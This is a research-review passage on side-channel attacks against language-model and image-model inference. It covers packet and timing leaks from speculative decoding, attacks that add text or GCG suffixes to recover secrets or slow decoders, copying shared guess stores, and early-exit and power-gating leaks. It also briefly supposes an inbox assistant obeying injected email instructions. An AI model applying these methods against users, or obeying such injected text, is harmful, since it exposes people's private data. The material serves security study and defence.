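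This experiment is much larger than Wei and colleagues' rephrasing test, and it suggests that the burst pattern can reveal a fairly specific topic. However, the medical prompts followed a template. When the researchers used a victim's trace to look up similar recordings, the medical prompts they retrieved had an average semantic similarity of 0.94 to the victim's prompt, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.47 for the legal prompts. This near-repetition may have made the medical topics easier to identify, which could explain the lower accuracy on legal topics, though the legal topics may simply be harder to separate.

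### How much of the leak comes from speculation

Packet sizes depend on word length as well as the number of tokens, so an attack that uses packet sizes may succeed partly because of a leak unrelated to speculation. Wei and colleagues checked this by padding every token to the same size, which left only the token counts visible. At temperature 0.3, accuracy against lookahead decoding on the exact questions fell from about 92 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. At temperature 1, it fell from about 61 percent to about 20 percent. BiLD still leaked heavily, with an accuracy of about 80 percent at temperature 0.3 and 30 percent at temperature 1.

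About half of the attack's success against lookahead decoding at low temperature, then, depended on word lengths. Speculation reveals which words were easy to guess, but it can blur their lengths by lumping several words together. An ordinary decoder that sent each token in its own packet would reveal the lengths more exactly. Testing whether speculation makes a service leak more overall would require running the same classifier on the same answers with speculation switched off. The number of packets also reveals roughly how long an answer is, and Wei and colleagues do not report cutting the answers to equal length.

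*Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) exploits both kinds of information together. It starts from a formal definition of security based on indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography. The usual form of this definition resembles Carlini and Nasr's coin-flip game, except that the attacker chooses the two messages. The messages must have equal length because encryption does not hide length. A streamed answer, however, exposes many lengths and times rather than a single length.

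Soleimani and colleagues use their attack to show that real streaming services are insecure under their framework. A service fails this kind of security definition if an attacker can tell apart even one pair of messages, such as Carlini and Nasr's two lists of numbers. Failing therefore proves that a leak exists, but not that it exposes anything a user would want to keep private.

The attack works backwards from the packets to the size of each token, and to whether the server produced that token with or without an optimisation such as speculative decoding. *NetEcho* has an example of how such a reconstruction can work. On one service, each token came with 264 bytes of formatting, so a packet with a single short token was about 266 bytes long. A packet of 804 bytes is about three times that size and must hold three tokens. Their text then has

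$$804 - 3 \times 264 = 12$$

characters in total. If the server uses standard speculative decoding, two of the three tokens were guesses that passed, and the target model supplied the third.

With this information, Soleimani and colleagues predicted private attributes of users in medical and financial applications with 71 to 92 percent accuracy on an open-source vLLM service and 50 to 90 percent on ChatGPT. These ranges are hard to compare with the other results, because 71 percent accuracy is weak for a yes-or-no attribute but strong for one with ten possible values. They also reflect both leaks together. In *NetEcho*'s tests on vLLM, adding word lengths to the burst pattern raised accuracy from 78 to 92 percent on diseases and from 65 to 90 percent on legal clauses. The burst pattern was almost useless in *NetEcho*'s tests on GPT-4o, which conflicts with Soleimani and colleagues' results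 on ChatGPT.

An eavesdropper can learn a good deal even without speculative decoding. Pouryousef and colleagues built a benchmark that does not depend on it, with ten prompts for each of six kinds of task, such as summaries, code and logic puzzles. They trained a classifier on 48 of the 60 prompts and tested it on the other 12, so it could not succeed by recognising a prompt. From the server's replies alone, it identified the kind of task 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. Using only timing, it was right 55.4 percent of the time. It most often confused code with mathematics, since both produce answers in many similar steps. Carlini and Nasr's results on medical and coding conversations may therefore partly reflect ordinary differences between the two kinds of answer.

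Few independent studies have checked the leak from speculative decoding. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier, 2026) brought the papers by Carlini and Nasr and by Wei and colleagues to a wide audience, and Jones and colleagues still cited those two papers in October 2026 as the work that had established the risk. *NetEcho* comes closest to a replication, but it used different models, prompts and classifiers, so it supports the general finding rather than any particular number.

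### What a list of fifty questions leaves out

A classifier trained on 50 questions will label any trace as one of them, even if the user asked for a recipe. If few of a user's questions are on the list, most of the labels will be false alarms unless the classifier can also reject unfamiliar traces, however well it recognises the listed questions. Wei and colleagues don't test whether their classifier can reject unfamiliar traces. They make the attacker's knowledge less exact by using rephrased questions and a separate list of diseases, but every trace still comes from a medical question.

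As the list grew from 5 questions to 50, at temperature 0.8, accuracy for lookahead decoding fell from 92 to 68 percent, and the attacker needed about nine recordings of each question instead of three to get close to the best accuracy. REST stayed at or just below 100 percent. BiLD showed no clear trend, with 48 percent at 5 questions and 52 percent at 50, but the smallest test had only 25 traces, so its result could easily be off by 10 points or more. People ask a general chatbot far more than fifty different questions, and these results are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on a list of thousands.

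The classifiers could improve, however. Wei and colleagues chose the random forest because it beat the alternatives, including a neural network that reached only 10 to 22 percent on lookahead decoding. They attribute the neural network's poor result to the small training set of 250 to 1,500 traces. The *NetEcho* results suggest that an attacker with more recordings might do much better with a neural network.

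A closed list of questions is also realistic for some services, such as the medical chatbot Wei and colleagues have in mind. If patients pick a question from a menu, the wording is the same every time, and the attacker can record every item in advance. The attack also worked on 50 common insurance questions. Across temperatures from 0.3 to 1, it identified 97 to 100 percent of traces with REST, 38 to 92 percent with BiLD and 17 to 59 percent with lookahead decoding. An eavesdropper on such a service could learn that someone owns a house or is worried about their health.

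## Can an attacker steer the leak toward a chosen secret?

An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt, unlike a passive eavesdropper, can choose text that makes the reply's timing depend on a particular secret. Carlini and Nasr compare this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker who cannot see a website's database sends queries that make the site respond differently depending on the data. Similarly, their attacker cannot read the reply and sees only when its pieces arrive.

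### One prompt, a hundred instructions

Suppose the victim's prompt is on a known list, and the attacker can make the victim's device send it many times, each time with a different instruction attached. Carlini and Nasr tested this with 1,000 questions from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions for language models, and wrote 100 instructions to attach, such as "speak like a pirate when answering".

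The attacker prepares by sending every question with every instruction, which takes at least 100,000 requests, and recording the packet gaps for the first 100 tokens of each reply. The attacker then trains a separate classifier for each instruction. When the victim's device sends the unknown question with all the instructions, each classifier judges one reply, and the attacker combines the results. If $O_j$ is the trace of the reply to instruction $j$, a natural way to combine them is to give each question $i$ the score

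$$\sum_{j} \log P(O_j \mid \text{question } i, \text{instruction } j)$$

and choose the question with the highest score.

With 100 instructions, the attack identified the question every time for each of the five speedups Carlini and Nasr tested. When they ignored network delay, 20 instructions were enough.

Even a weak leak is enough here. Picking one question out of 1,000 takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits of information. Spread over 100 replies, that is 0.1 bits per reply, about as much as you get from an answer that is right 68 percent of the time to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The replies must provide fresh evidence, so the attacker varies the instruction. Sending an identical prompt 100 times at a low temperature would mostly produce the same trace.

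The result depends on the list. The Alpaca questions are about many different subjects, so their answers have little in common. 1,000 possible phone numbers would probably be much harder to tell apart, since a story about a unicorn reads much the same whichever number comes before it.

### A question the draft model gets wrong

For secrets that are not on a short list, Carlini and Nasr built a different attack that exploits the gap in ability between the draft and target models. They put a number from 1 to 1,000 in the prompt and told the model not to reveal it. The attacker adds a yes-or-no question about the number, worded so that the target model answers it correctly but the draft model does not.

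The first token of the reply is slow in any case, because the draft model has to write five guesses and the target model has to check them. If the target accepts the first guess, the second token follows at once. Otherwise, the server sends a replacement and has to run another iteration before it can send a second token. The delay before the second token therefore shows whether the target accepted the first guess.

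In the ideal case for the attacker, the draft model always outputs "no" and the target model always outputs the right answer. The overlap $\beta$ between their predictions is then 1 when the right answer is "no" and 0 when it is "yes", so a late second token means "yes". A question that both models answer correctly is useless to the attacker, because $\beta$ is 1 whatever the answer is.

Most simple questions are useless in this way. When Carlini and Nasr asked whether the first digit was X, they could infer the right answer from the timing only 56.2 percent of the time. They then had GPT-4o rephrase the question, tested the new versions on the two models, kept the ten best and repeated this for ten rounds, which produced 910 candidate questions. The search cost about 20 cents in GPT-4o calls and took less than an hour on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The table shows the original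 question and two of the later versions.

| Question | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Is the first digit in the number X? | 56.2% |

| Is the initial digit of the number a X? Yes or no? | 90.2% |
| When looking at that number, is X the initial digit? Yes or no? | 97.2% |

The best questions are slightly awkward. The small draft model answers "no" to the last question whatever the number is, while the large target model answers it correctly 97 percent of the time. The target model had 7 billion parameters, and Carlini and Nasr give the draft model's size as 1.5 billion in one place and 2 billion in another. With a 70-billion-parameter target and a 7-billion-parameter draft model, the best question reached 99.3 percent, so using a more capable draft model did not protect the secret.

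These rates are for one question about one digit. Carlini and Nasr's abstract mentions recovering phone numbers and credit card numbers, but the secrets in this experiment had at most four digits. A 16-digit card number would take up to 160 questions, one for each possible value of each digit. If errors were independent, all 160 answers would be right about 1 percent of the time at a success rate of 97.2 percent, and 32 percent of the time at 99.3 percent. Exactly one value of each digit should get a yes, so the attacker would notice many of the errors and could ask again in different words.

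Carlini and Nasr acknowledge that the attack sometimes gets a digit wrong. They plan to narrow the secret to a few thousand candidates and then identify it by the repeated-query method. But those candidates would be nearly identical prompts, unlike the Alpaca questions, and the attacker would have to record traces of a new list for each victim. There is therefore good evidence that the attack can read one digit, but little that it can recover a whole card number.

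They also tried giving the attacker full access to both models, which makes it possible to compute how each change to the added text would affect the models' predictions. They used GCG, a method that builds an adversarial suffix, often a meaningless string of characters, by swapping tokens one at a time. GCG needs a smooth quantity to maximise, and response time isn't one, so they used

$$\Pr_{\text{target}}[y \mid x] - \Pr_{\text{draft}}[y \mid x]$$

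where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a word such as "yes" or "no". This worked in under 30 minutes when the victim's prompt came from a small known set. For the secret number, they never found a suffix that worked reliably across many numbers, even though rephrasing had already shown that suitable text exists. The failure is thus a limit of the search method, and a better one might succeed.

### Copying the store of guesses

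For an attacker who is a customer of the service and can read the replies, the secret is the text store where REST looks up matching passages to make its guesses. This store may contain company documents or other people's conversations. When several tokens arrive together, all but the last must be in the store, because REST has no other source of guesses. The target model supplies the last token, which may not be in the store. By recording which tokens arrive together, the customer can identify phrases in the reply that also occur in the store.

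Wei and colleagues tried three kinds of prompts to make the model produce as many of these phrases as possible. They asked for random paragraphs, paragraphs built from the 10,000 most common English words, and continuations of sequences that had already leaked. The table gives the number of different sequences each method extracted, averaged over three runs.

| What the customer asks for | After 20 minutes | After 3 hours |
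|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Paragraphs with common words | 31,000 | 190,000 |
| Continuations of leaked sequences | 35,000 | 200,000 |

Random paragraphs yielded about 17 new sequences per second in the first 20 minutes but about 5 afterwards. Continuations still yielded about 17 per second, probably because a leaked sequence is often part of a longer stored passage.

It is hard to tell from these counts how much harm the attack could do. The store held conversations from a public dataset, so the experiment exposed nothing private, and a stock phrase such as "on the other hand" counts as a sequence even though almost any store would contain it. The model also has to write a phrase before a burst can confirm that the phrase is in the store, and it is unlikely to write a patient's name next to a diagnosis by chance. An attacker who suspected a particular diagnosis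 could ask the model to repeat a sentence containing the name and the diagnosis, then see whether the diagnosis arrived in a burst, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

Stores of this kind are now in use. *SuffixDecoding* (Oliaro, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a decoder that draws its guesses from earlier outputs of the same service. The decoder made some agent tasks up to 5.3 times as fast, and the paper estimates that a typical server could hold about a month of generated text. Snowflake's *SuffixDecoding at Production Scale with Arctic Inference and vLLM* (2025) reports that one shared structure stores the responses to previous requests and that the method is now part of vLLM.

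According to the documentation for this feature, vLLM's *Suffix Decoding*, any request can draw guesses from the responses to all other requests, and the number of accepted guesses "shows in decode speed". This holds even when the operator gives customers different values of `cache_salt`, a setting that keeps their prompt caches separate. By default, the store holds a million tokens, or about 3,300 answers of 300 tokens each, and deletes the oldest answers first.

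Such a store holds other customers' recent answers, which are more sensitive than REST's public conversations. It is also harder to probe in one respect, because the decoder copies from the current prompt as well. A request to repeat a suspected sentence would run fast whether or not the sentence was in the store, so the attacker would have to get the model to write the sentence without including it in the prompt.

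Wei and colleagues recommend using only public text for guesses, with personal details removed. That works for REST, but a decoder that gains its speed from recent answers would lose that gain. vLLM has a setting that turns off the shared store, so the decoder copies only from the current request.

A customer can also work out how an operator has configured the decoder. Lookahead decoding stores sequences of length $N$, a setting that limits each iteration to $N - 1$ tokens. Wei and colleagues asked the model to repeat the letter A 60 times, which was predictable enough for the decoder to reach that limit. The largest bursts had 3, 4 and 5 tokens when $N$ was 4, 5 and 6, respectively.

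Another setting, $G$, is the number of continuations the decoder stores for each token. To find it, the researchers had the model repeat a set of phrases that all began with "I run". With $G$ set to 3, the decoder could store the continuations of three such phrases, and it guessed nearly every token correctly after the first few. When they added a fourth phrase, each new continuation pushed out an old one that the decoder would need again, so its guess failed after every "run". Wei and colleagues regard these settings as trade secrets. Leaking them would hurt the company more than its users, though an attacker might use them to build a closer copy of the service to practice on.

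### Slowing the decoder on purpose

Added text can also make the draft model's guesses fail more often overall. *Speedbumps* (Jones and colleagues) considers an attacker who controls a document that an application inserts into a prompt, such as a news publisher whose article goes to a summarising service. The attacker adds a 20-token string that reduces the expected number of accepted guesses, so the service must run the target model more often per token of its answer.

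Jones and colleagues tested seven decoding methods with Vicuna-13B. Their more widely applicable attack reduced the speedup by an average of 12.2 percent on code, 18 percent on maths and 36.8 percent on summaries. The effect was largest for EAGLE-3 on summaries, where the yield fell from 5.68 to 1.77 tokens per iteration. At temperature 1, the attack made EAGLE-3 slightly slower on summaries than decoding without speculation. On maths and summaries, random strings of the same length changed the yield by at most 0.04 tokens per iteration, so extra text alone did not explain the slowdown.

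Most of the slowdown came from changing what the model wrote. In the EAGLE-3 test, the score for agreement with a reference summary fell from 24.2 to 9.7. When the researchers penalised such changes on maths problems, most configurations regained 70 to 93 percent of the accuracy they had lost, but the attack lost 66 to 95 percent of its effect on the yield.

Two other teams report attacks that are harder to notice. In *Mistletoe*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) restricted their search to text that should leave the target model's predictions almost unchanged. In *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) increased the average time for a maths answer from 26 to 42 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 82.1 to 80.2 percent. Jones and colleagues note that Wang's team placed its string after the marker that opens the model's turn, where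 the author of a news article could not put it. This may explain some of the difference, although the two teams also used different models.

None of these attacks reveals anything private, as Jones and colleagues say of their own. The added string lowers acceptance whatever else is in the prompt, but a privacy leak requires acceptance to depend on the secret's value. A string that reduced every reply to one token per iteration would flatten the trace and hide the speculation pattern from an eavesdropper. A string that lowers acceptance for any prompt is also easier to find than one whose effect depends on the secret, which may be why gradient-guided search succeeded here but failed on Carlini and Nasr's secret number.

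The leak could still help someone who wants to slow a service down. These searches need full access to the target model. When Jones and colleagues tried strings from their more widely applicable attack on another Vicuna model, only 12 to 43 percent of the effect remained. The researchers suggest that an attacker might instead read the acceptance pattern from the timing of a live service and tune the string against it directly.

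### Who could carry out these attacks?

The repeated-query and capability-gap attacks require an attacker who can add text to the prompt, make the device resend the secret many times, and time the replies. Carlini and Nasr give the example of a dishonest maker of a research tool, who can do all three. But a company that writes the software on a user's device could usually have the software send back the secret directly. The company would need a timing attack only if it controlled the prompt template but not the program, for instance because outsiders audit the code.

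When an application inserts emails, documents or web pages into its prompts, many more people can add text to them. However, someone who writes a web page usually cannot observe the encrypted reply sent to the user. If an AI agent visits the page, the site receives only the agent's requests. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six web agents and found that the timing of these requests mostly reflects the design of the agent system. A delay of a few dozen milliseconds before one token would be very hard to detect from that timing.

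A hostile website has better methods, which don't depend on speculative decoding. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares six signals that a site can use to learn what an agent knows about its user. Fluctuating delays make timing less reliable, and the most practical signal is which of several links the agent opens. *AgentTell* (2026) studies how a site can infer from an agent's actions what the agent learned on a site it visited earlier.

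An attacker who could both write to the victim and watch the victim's network would be more dangerous. For example, an employer could email a question to an employee whose AI assistant reads the whole inbox. But Carlini and Nasr's signal is in the second token of a reply that immediately answers the attacker's question. An assistant summarising an inbox would probably start with something else, and a reasoning model writes hidden text first. If the assistant did obey instructions in an email, the attacker could tell it to write a long reply for yes and a short one for no. An observer could see that difference even on a server without speculative decoding.

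The customer who copies a store of guesses needs only an account and a server that reveals which tokens came from the same iteration. That position is easier to obtain than those required by the other privacy attacks here. Whether the attack exposes anything sensitive depends mainly on what text the operator has put in the store.

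## What do early exit and layer skipping reveal about an input?

Speculative decoding runs the full target model fewer times, while early exit and layer skipping save work within a single run by sending easy inputs through only part of the network. Most of the evidence on what early exit and layer skipping leak comes from image classifiers, not language models. A classifier returns one label per image, so an observer gets one response time instead of a trace of several hundred timing gaps.

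### When a network stops early

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. A multi-exit network also has small classifiers, called exits, attached to some of the intermediate layers. Each exit turns the features computed so far into a probability $y_i$ for each possible label $i$. If the probabilities are concentrated enough on one label, the network returns that label and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it continues to the next exit, and the last exit always gives an answer.

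There are two common tests for "decisive enough". One compares the highest probability, $\max_i y_i$, with a threshold and stops if it is higher. The other uses the entropy,

$$-\sum_i y_i \log y_i$$

which is low when one label has nearly all the probability, and stops if it is below a threshold. With two labels, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give an entropy of about 0.20, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69.

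The operator chooses the threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, looked for thresholds that kept accuracy about the same as without early exits. When VGG-16, a standard image classifier, sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, these thresholds halved the arithmetic per image, from 0.63 to 0.31 billion operations.

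Other networks skip layers in the middle. In SkipNet, a small gating network uses the output of the previous layer to determine whether the next block of layers runs. BlockDrop has a separate policy network that processes the image once, at the start, and selects all the blocks to run. Cascades such as RANet first process a low-resolution version of the image, which takes less computation, and move on to versions that take more only if the result is uncertain.

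### From response time to label

Because exits sit at fixed depths, response times come in steps. Suppose a network that processes images has three exits, which produce outputs after 2, 5 and 9 milliseconds. An observer who sees a 2-millisecond response knows the image left at the first exit. This reveals something about the image only if some kinds of image leave there more often than others.

Say that 80 percent of images in class A leave at the first exit, but only 20 percent of those in class B. If the two classes are equally common, a 2-millisecond answer means that the image belongs to A with probability

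$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

If only one image in ten belongs to A, a 2-millisecond answer raises the probability of A from 10 to 31 percent. If the classes are equally common, and 5 percent of A and 50 percent of B reach the last exit, a 9-millisecond answer means a 91 percent probability of B. An observer who knows that two images share a class and sees a 2-millisecond answer to each can be 94 percent sure that both belong to A, if the two exits are otherwise independent.

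Although designers don't intend it, inputs from some classes exit early more often because they are easier to recognise. Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann (2023), in *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks*, give an example from a network that recognises spoken words. Its average confidence was 0.83 when it predicted "on" and 0.76 for "off". With one threshold for all words, it exited early for 62 percent of "on" predictions and 33 percent of "off" predictions. If both words were equally common, an early exit would mean "on" about 65 percent of the time.

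An attacker can easily tell where a model exited from how long it took to run. Li and colleagues did this with nearly 100 percent accuracy when each model had a graphics chip (GPU) to itself, and *Weaponizing the Exit* reports over 99 percent accuracy in real deployments. How much an attacker learns therefore depends mainly on how closely the exit point correlates with the secret.

### Timing another customer's images

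Akinsanya and Brennan measured what response times reveal about the inputs to six adaptive image classifiers in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks* (2024). Their attacker is a customer of the same service who shares a local network with the victim. The attacker can't read the victim's encrypted traffic but knows when the victim sends an image and can time each response. The attack also requires the server to process images one at a time, not in batches.

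As in fingerprinting, the attacker first times labelled images similar to the victim's and trains a small neural network to predict the label from the time alone. The researchers also grouped the times into clusters by drawing a smooth curve through their distribution and cutting it at the low points, then measured the attack's accuracy within each cluster.

The images came from four collections: CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones; photographs of benign and malignant skin moles; and faces in three age groups. The table shows some of the results. SDN (Shallow-Deep Network) and Branchy-AlexNet are early-exit networks.

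| Network and images | Random guessing | All images | Best time cluster | Share of images in that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branchy-AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 16.1% | 22.2% | 28.8% |
| BlockDrop, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 25.9% | 98.9% | 4.8% |
| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 17.6% | 61.0% | 1.7% |
| BlockDrop, CIFAR-100 | 5% | 5.1% | 100% | 0.04% |
| Branchy-AlexNet, moles | 50% | 70.4% | 82.6% | 27.3% |
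| RANet, moles | 50% | 72.3% | 95.1% | 23.4% |
| SDN, faces | 33.3% | 43.2% | 94.3% | 5.4% |
| RANet, faces | 33.3% | 44.0% | 81.4% | 12.8% |

Akinsanya and Brennan report an improvement of up to 9.89 times over guessing, but that figure is for the best BlockDrop cluster, which contains fewer than one image in twenty. Over all CIFAR-10 images, the improvement is 2.6 times. Still, timing alone identifies the label of 98.9 percent of the images in that cluster, so the cluster probably consists almost entirely of one class. Since each class makes up a tenth of the images, timing would then reveal the label of nearly half the images in that class.

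Some of the best clusters are also small enough for luck to matter. The 94.29 percent accuracy for faces matches 33 correct guesses out of 35, and if the test was that small, the true accuracy could be from about 81 to 98 percent. Each recorded time was also an average over five requests for the same image. A victim usually sends an image only once, so a real attack would probably be less accurate.

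However, the control experiment shows convincingly that the leak came from the adaptive computation. The researchers ran the same attack on three ordinary networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-110, with the mole and face images. The attack's overall accuracy was 46.5 to 50 percent on moles and 31.6 to 34.6 percent on faces, no better than guessing.

### What a fast answer says about a mole

All four early-exit and cascade networks learned to recognise benign moles sooner than malignant ones, so a fast answer suggests that a mole is benign. About 95 percent of the images in RANet's fastest cluster were benign. Since the test contained equal numbers of both kinds, about 64 percent of the slower images must have been malignant.

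In a real clinic, most moles are benign, so an observer could infer much less from a slow answer. If 5 percent of moles were malignant, the RANet results imply that a slow answer would raise the probability of malignancy to about 8 or 9 percent. An insurer might misuse that information across thousands of customers, but it would be a poor basis for conclusions about any one person.

All four networks classified faces of people under 20 or over 50 more easily than faces of people in between. But different CIFAR-10 classes were easy for BlockDrop and SkipNet. An attacker therefore can't assume that a class that was fast on one network will be fast on another, and has to time the actual service.

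The operator's settings change who is exposed. With a strict threshold on Branchy-AlexNet, only 0.7 percent of faces fell into the fastest cluster, but the attack was right about all of those in the test. With a loose threshold, 46 percent of faces fell into that cluster, and the attack was right about only 37 percent of them, barely better than guessing. The attack's overall accuracy was similar, at 43 percent with the strict threshold and 41 percent with the loose one. The loose threshold cut the test's running time from 47.2 to 34.9 seconds, so a faster setting doesn't always leak more. With SDN, though, loosening the threshold from its middle setting raised the attack's overall accuracy from 43 to 48 percent.

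Layer skipping can reveal more about an input when the network is deeper. A BlockDrop network with 54 blocks used 469 different combinations of blocks, and the attack's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25.9 percent. A network with 15 blocks used 53 combinations, and accuracy fell to 10.7 percent, almost the same as guessing. Akinsanya and Brennan suggest that more paths through the network divide the images into smaller groups, which seems plausible, though they compared only two sizes of each layer-skipping network.

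The attack also worked on a cloud server about 700 miles away, though accuracy for the best cluster fell from 95.1 to 86.5 percent for RANet on moles and from 98.9 to 76.1 percent for BlockDrop on CIFAR-10.

### When silence gives away the exit

Kannan and colleagues studied a network split between a battery-powered sensor and a server. The sensor runs the first layers and the first exit. If that exit is confident, the sensor keeps the result and transmits nothing. Otherwise it sends its intermediate values to the server, which runs the remaining layers. The connection is encrypted, but anyone within radio range can tell whether a message was sent, without measuring small delays.

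If a sensor takes one measurement per second, a four-second gap between messages means that the three measurements in between exited early. Early exits save energy because the sensor sends nothing for those measurements. On the small processor the researchers tested, an early exit used about 0.06 millijoules, while continuing to the server used about 33, mostly for the radio.

When a network has only two exits, observing which one a single input takes can't distinguish between ten labels. But consecutive sensor readings often share a label, since someone who is walking now will probably still be walking a second later. Kannan and colleagues therefore took blocks of ten readings, most of them with the same label, and trained a classifier to infer the network's most frequent prediction in each block from the number of early exits.

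The experiments covered ten datasets: six image collections, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, handwritten digits and traffic signs, two sets of motion data, one set of spoken commands and one set of food-quality measurements. The baseline was the attack's accuracy on networks that exit at random, where the exits reveal nothing about the prediction. On networks with confidence-based exits, the attack was on average 1.85 to 1.87 times as accurate as the baseline, depending on the confidence measure. These averages use only the most revealing of 21 exit rates for each dataset, so they describe the worst case.

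The attack's accuracy varied widely between datasets. On the food-quality data, which have only two labels, the attack identified up to 100 percent of the predictions. On handwritten digits, it was right 27.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.3 percent for random exits, and on spoken commands 28.8 percent, compared with 12.1 percent. This is clear evidence of a leak, but most of the attacker's guesses about digits or commands would still be wrong.

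These attackers could practise on a copy of the victim's network. Without one, attackers can train a substitute on related data, and an attack built this way was 1.56 times as accurate as the baseline. In one test, the substitute recognised spoken digits and the victim's network recognised handwritten ones. The attack was still right 20.2 percent of the time, because some digits, such as zero and seven, had similar exit rates in both networks. By contrast, different classes were easy for BlockDrop and SkipNet, so how well a leak transfers probably depends on the task and the network's design.

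The researchers also ran the whole attack on a real sensor processor with an encrypted Bluetooth connection. From the recorded packets, they recovered the correct exits and identified the person's main activity in 52 percent of the blocks, compared with 12 percent for random exits. That 12 percent is only six correct guesses out of 50 blocks. Random exits gave 18 to 20 percent in simulation, which is a fairer baseline but still less than half the attack's accuracy.

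### Was this record in the training data?

Exits can also reveal information about a network's training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and wants to know whether the developer used it for training. If a hospital trained the network on its own patients' files, confirming that a file was used would reveal that the person had been treated there.

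Membership inference attacks work because networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Early exits at first seem to weaken these attacks. Li and colleagues tested a standard attack that uses the network's output probabilities, with equal numbers of training and other records, so that guessing would be right half the time. The attack was right 71 percent of the time against an ordinary ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, but only 54 percent of the time against a version with early exits. The early exits are in effect smaller networks, which memorise less. Malandrino and Levorato also found that early exits reduced membership inference in federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data.

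However, the exit a record takes also helps reveal whether it was in the training data. Training records tend to leave early because the network is confident about them. Later exits memorise more, so the usual signs of membership are clearer among records that reach them. When Li and colleagues gave the attack the exit as well as the probabilities, its accuracy on a WideResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100 rose from 68 to 77 percent.

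This attacker chooses the input and can send it again and again to average out noise in the timing. If the response times of two neighbouring exits differ by $\Delta$ and random delays have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of requests needed to distinguish them at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

$$N \geq 2 \left( \frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\Delta} \right)^2$$

For the exits at 2 and 5 milliseconds in the earlier example, an attacker needs one request to tell them apart if $\sigma$ is 1 millisecond, but 86 if $\sigma$ is 10 milliseconds. An eavesdropper who sees a victim send an image only once can't average out the noise over repeated requests.

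A busy machine also adds noise to the timing. When Li and colleagues ran four models on each GPU instead of one, the average accuracy of inferring which exit an input took fell from nearly 100 percent to between 71 and 99.7 percent, depending on the network and the images. The membership attack still did better with these less accurate guesses than with no exit information.

### When both paths take the same time

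In the attacks described so far, the sign of a short path was a shorter response time or a missing message. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, found a way to tell whether an input exited early even when both paths take the same time. They used AMX, a matrix multiplication unit inside each core of recent Intel server processors.

The processor saves electricity by switching off parts of this unit when it is idle, a technique called power gating. The next multiplication then has to wait for the unit to power back up. This wait is about 50 clock cycles if the unit was in use a moment ago and up to 20,000 cycles, or about 10 microseconds, after a long pause, with three stages in between.

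The attacker runs a program on the same core as the victim's network. After the network has processed an input, the program times a single multiplication, which is faster if the network used the matrix unit recently. The two paths differ in when they last use the unit, so the attacker can tell which one the input took without timing the network itself. This is a problem for defences that only make every response take equally long.

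Kalyanapu and colleagues tested the method on a six-layer image network trained on handwritten digits, with an exit after the second layer. Although the short and full paths took essentially the same time, the attack correctly identified which one an input took in 99.72 percent of 20,000 trials. It was less reliable when the early exit skipped fewer layers. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 1 when the exit skipped four layers and 0.85 when it skipped two.

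They also built a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 24 layers and an exit after the twelfth. The attack identified the exit every time. The researchers then used it for membership inference, with 81 percent accuracy. It correctly flagged 78 percent of the training records and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the others. If only one candidate record in a hundred had been in the training data, about 95 percent of the flagged records would have been false alarms.

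The equal-time condition applied to the image network. For a transformer, the researchers show that total running times differ by about 500,000 cycles between training records and other records, so an ordinary timing attack might have worked there too. GATEBLEED is hard to carry out against a stranger because the attacker's program has to share a core with the victim's. It also doesn't apply to models that run on GPUs without this matrix unit. Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants in June 2024.

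### What is known about language models

GATEBLEED's transformer experiment comes closest to a test on a language model, but it is still far from one. The transformer was small, with a hidden size of 256, and Kalyanapu and colleagues did not time a generated answer token by token. In a chatbot with early exit, each token could exit at a different layer, and the observer would see a sequence of exits.

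Nobody seems to have published a timing attack on such a model. Carlini and Nasr come closest with mixture-of-depths, a method that trains a language model to skip layers that seem unnecessary. They call it vulnerable based only on their study of the algorithm, because there was no public implementation to test. Their list of speedups includes no early-exit method.

Kalyanapu and colleagues tested a related design, the mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to one or a few of several sub-networks called experts. Their router chose between an expert with 24 layers and a shallower one. The attack identified the chosen expert every time when the two differed by at least eight layers, 82 percent of the time when they differed by four, and 46 percent when they differed by two, which is no better than guessing. They patterned the model on Mixtral, but Mixtral's experts are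 all the same size, so this result is weak evidence about Mixtral itself.

In principle, per-token exits should leak information about the input. Suppose a model needs 32 milliseconds to run all its layers for one token and 16 to reach an early exit. If it served one user at a time, an observer could tell from the gaps between tokens which ones were easy, much as bursts show this for speculative decoding. Unlike a speculative decoder, which can send several tokens in one larger packet, a model with early exit still produces one token per run, so the observer would have to rely on timing rather than packet size.

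A token's early exit can affect the timing of later tokens. To generate a token, a language model looks up stored values for all the earlier tokens at every layer. A token that exited at layer 12 has no stored values for the layers above, so the system has to fill them in. If it does this while generating a later token, part of the delay shows up in that token's timing.

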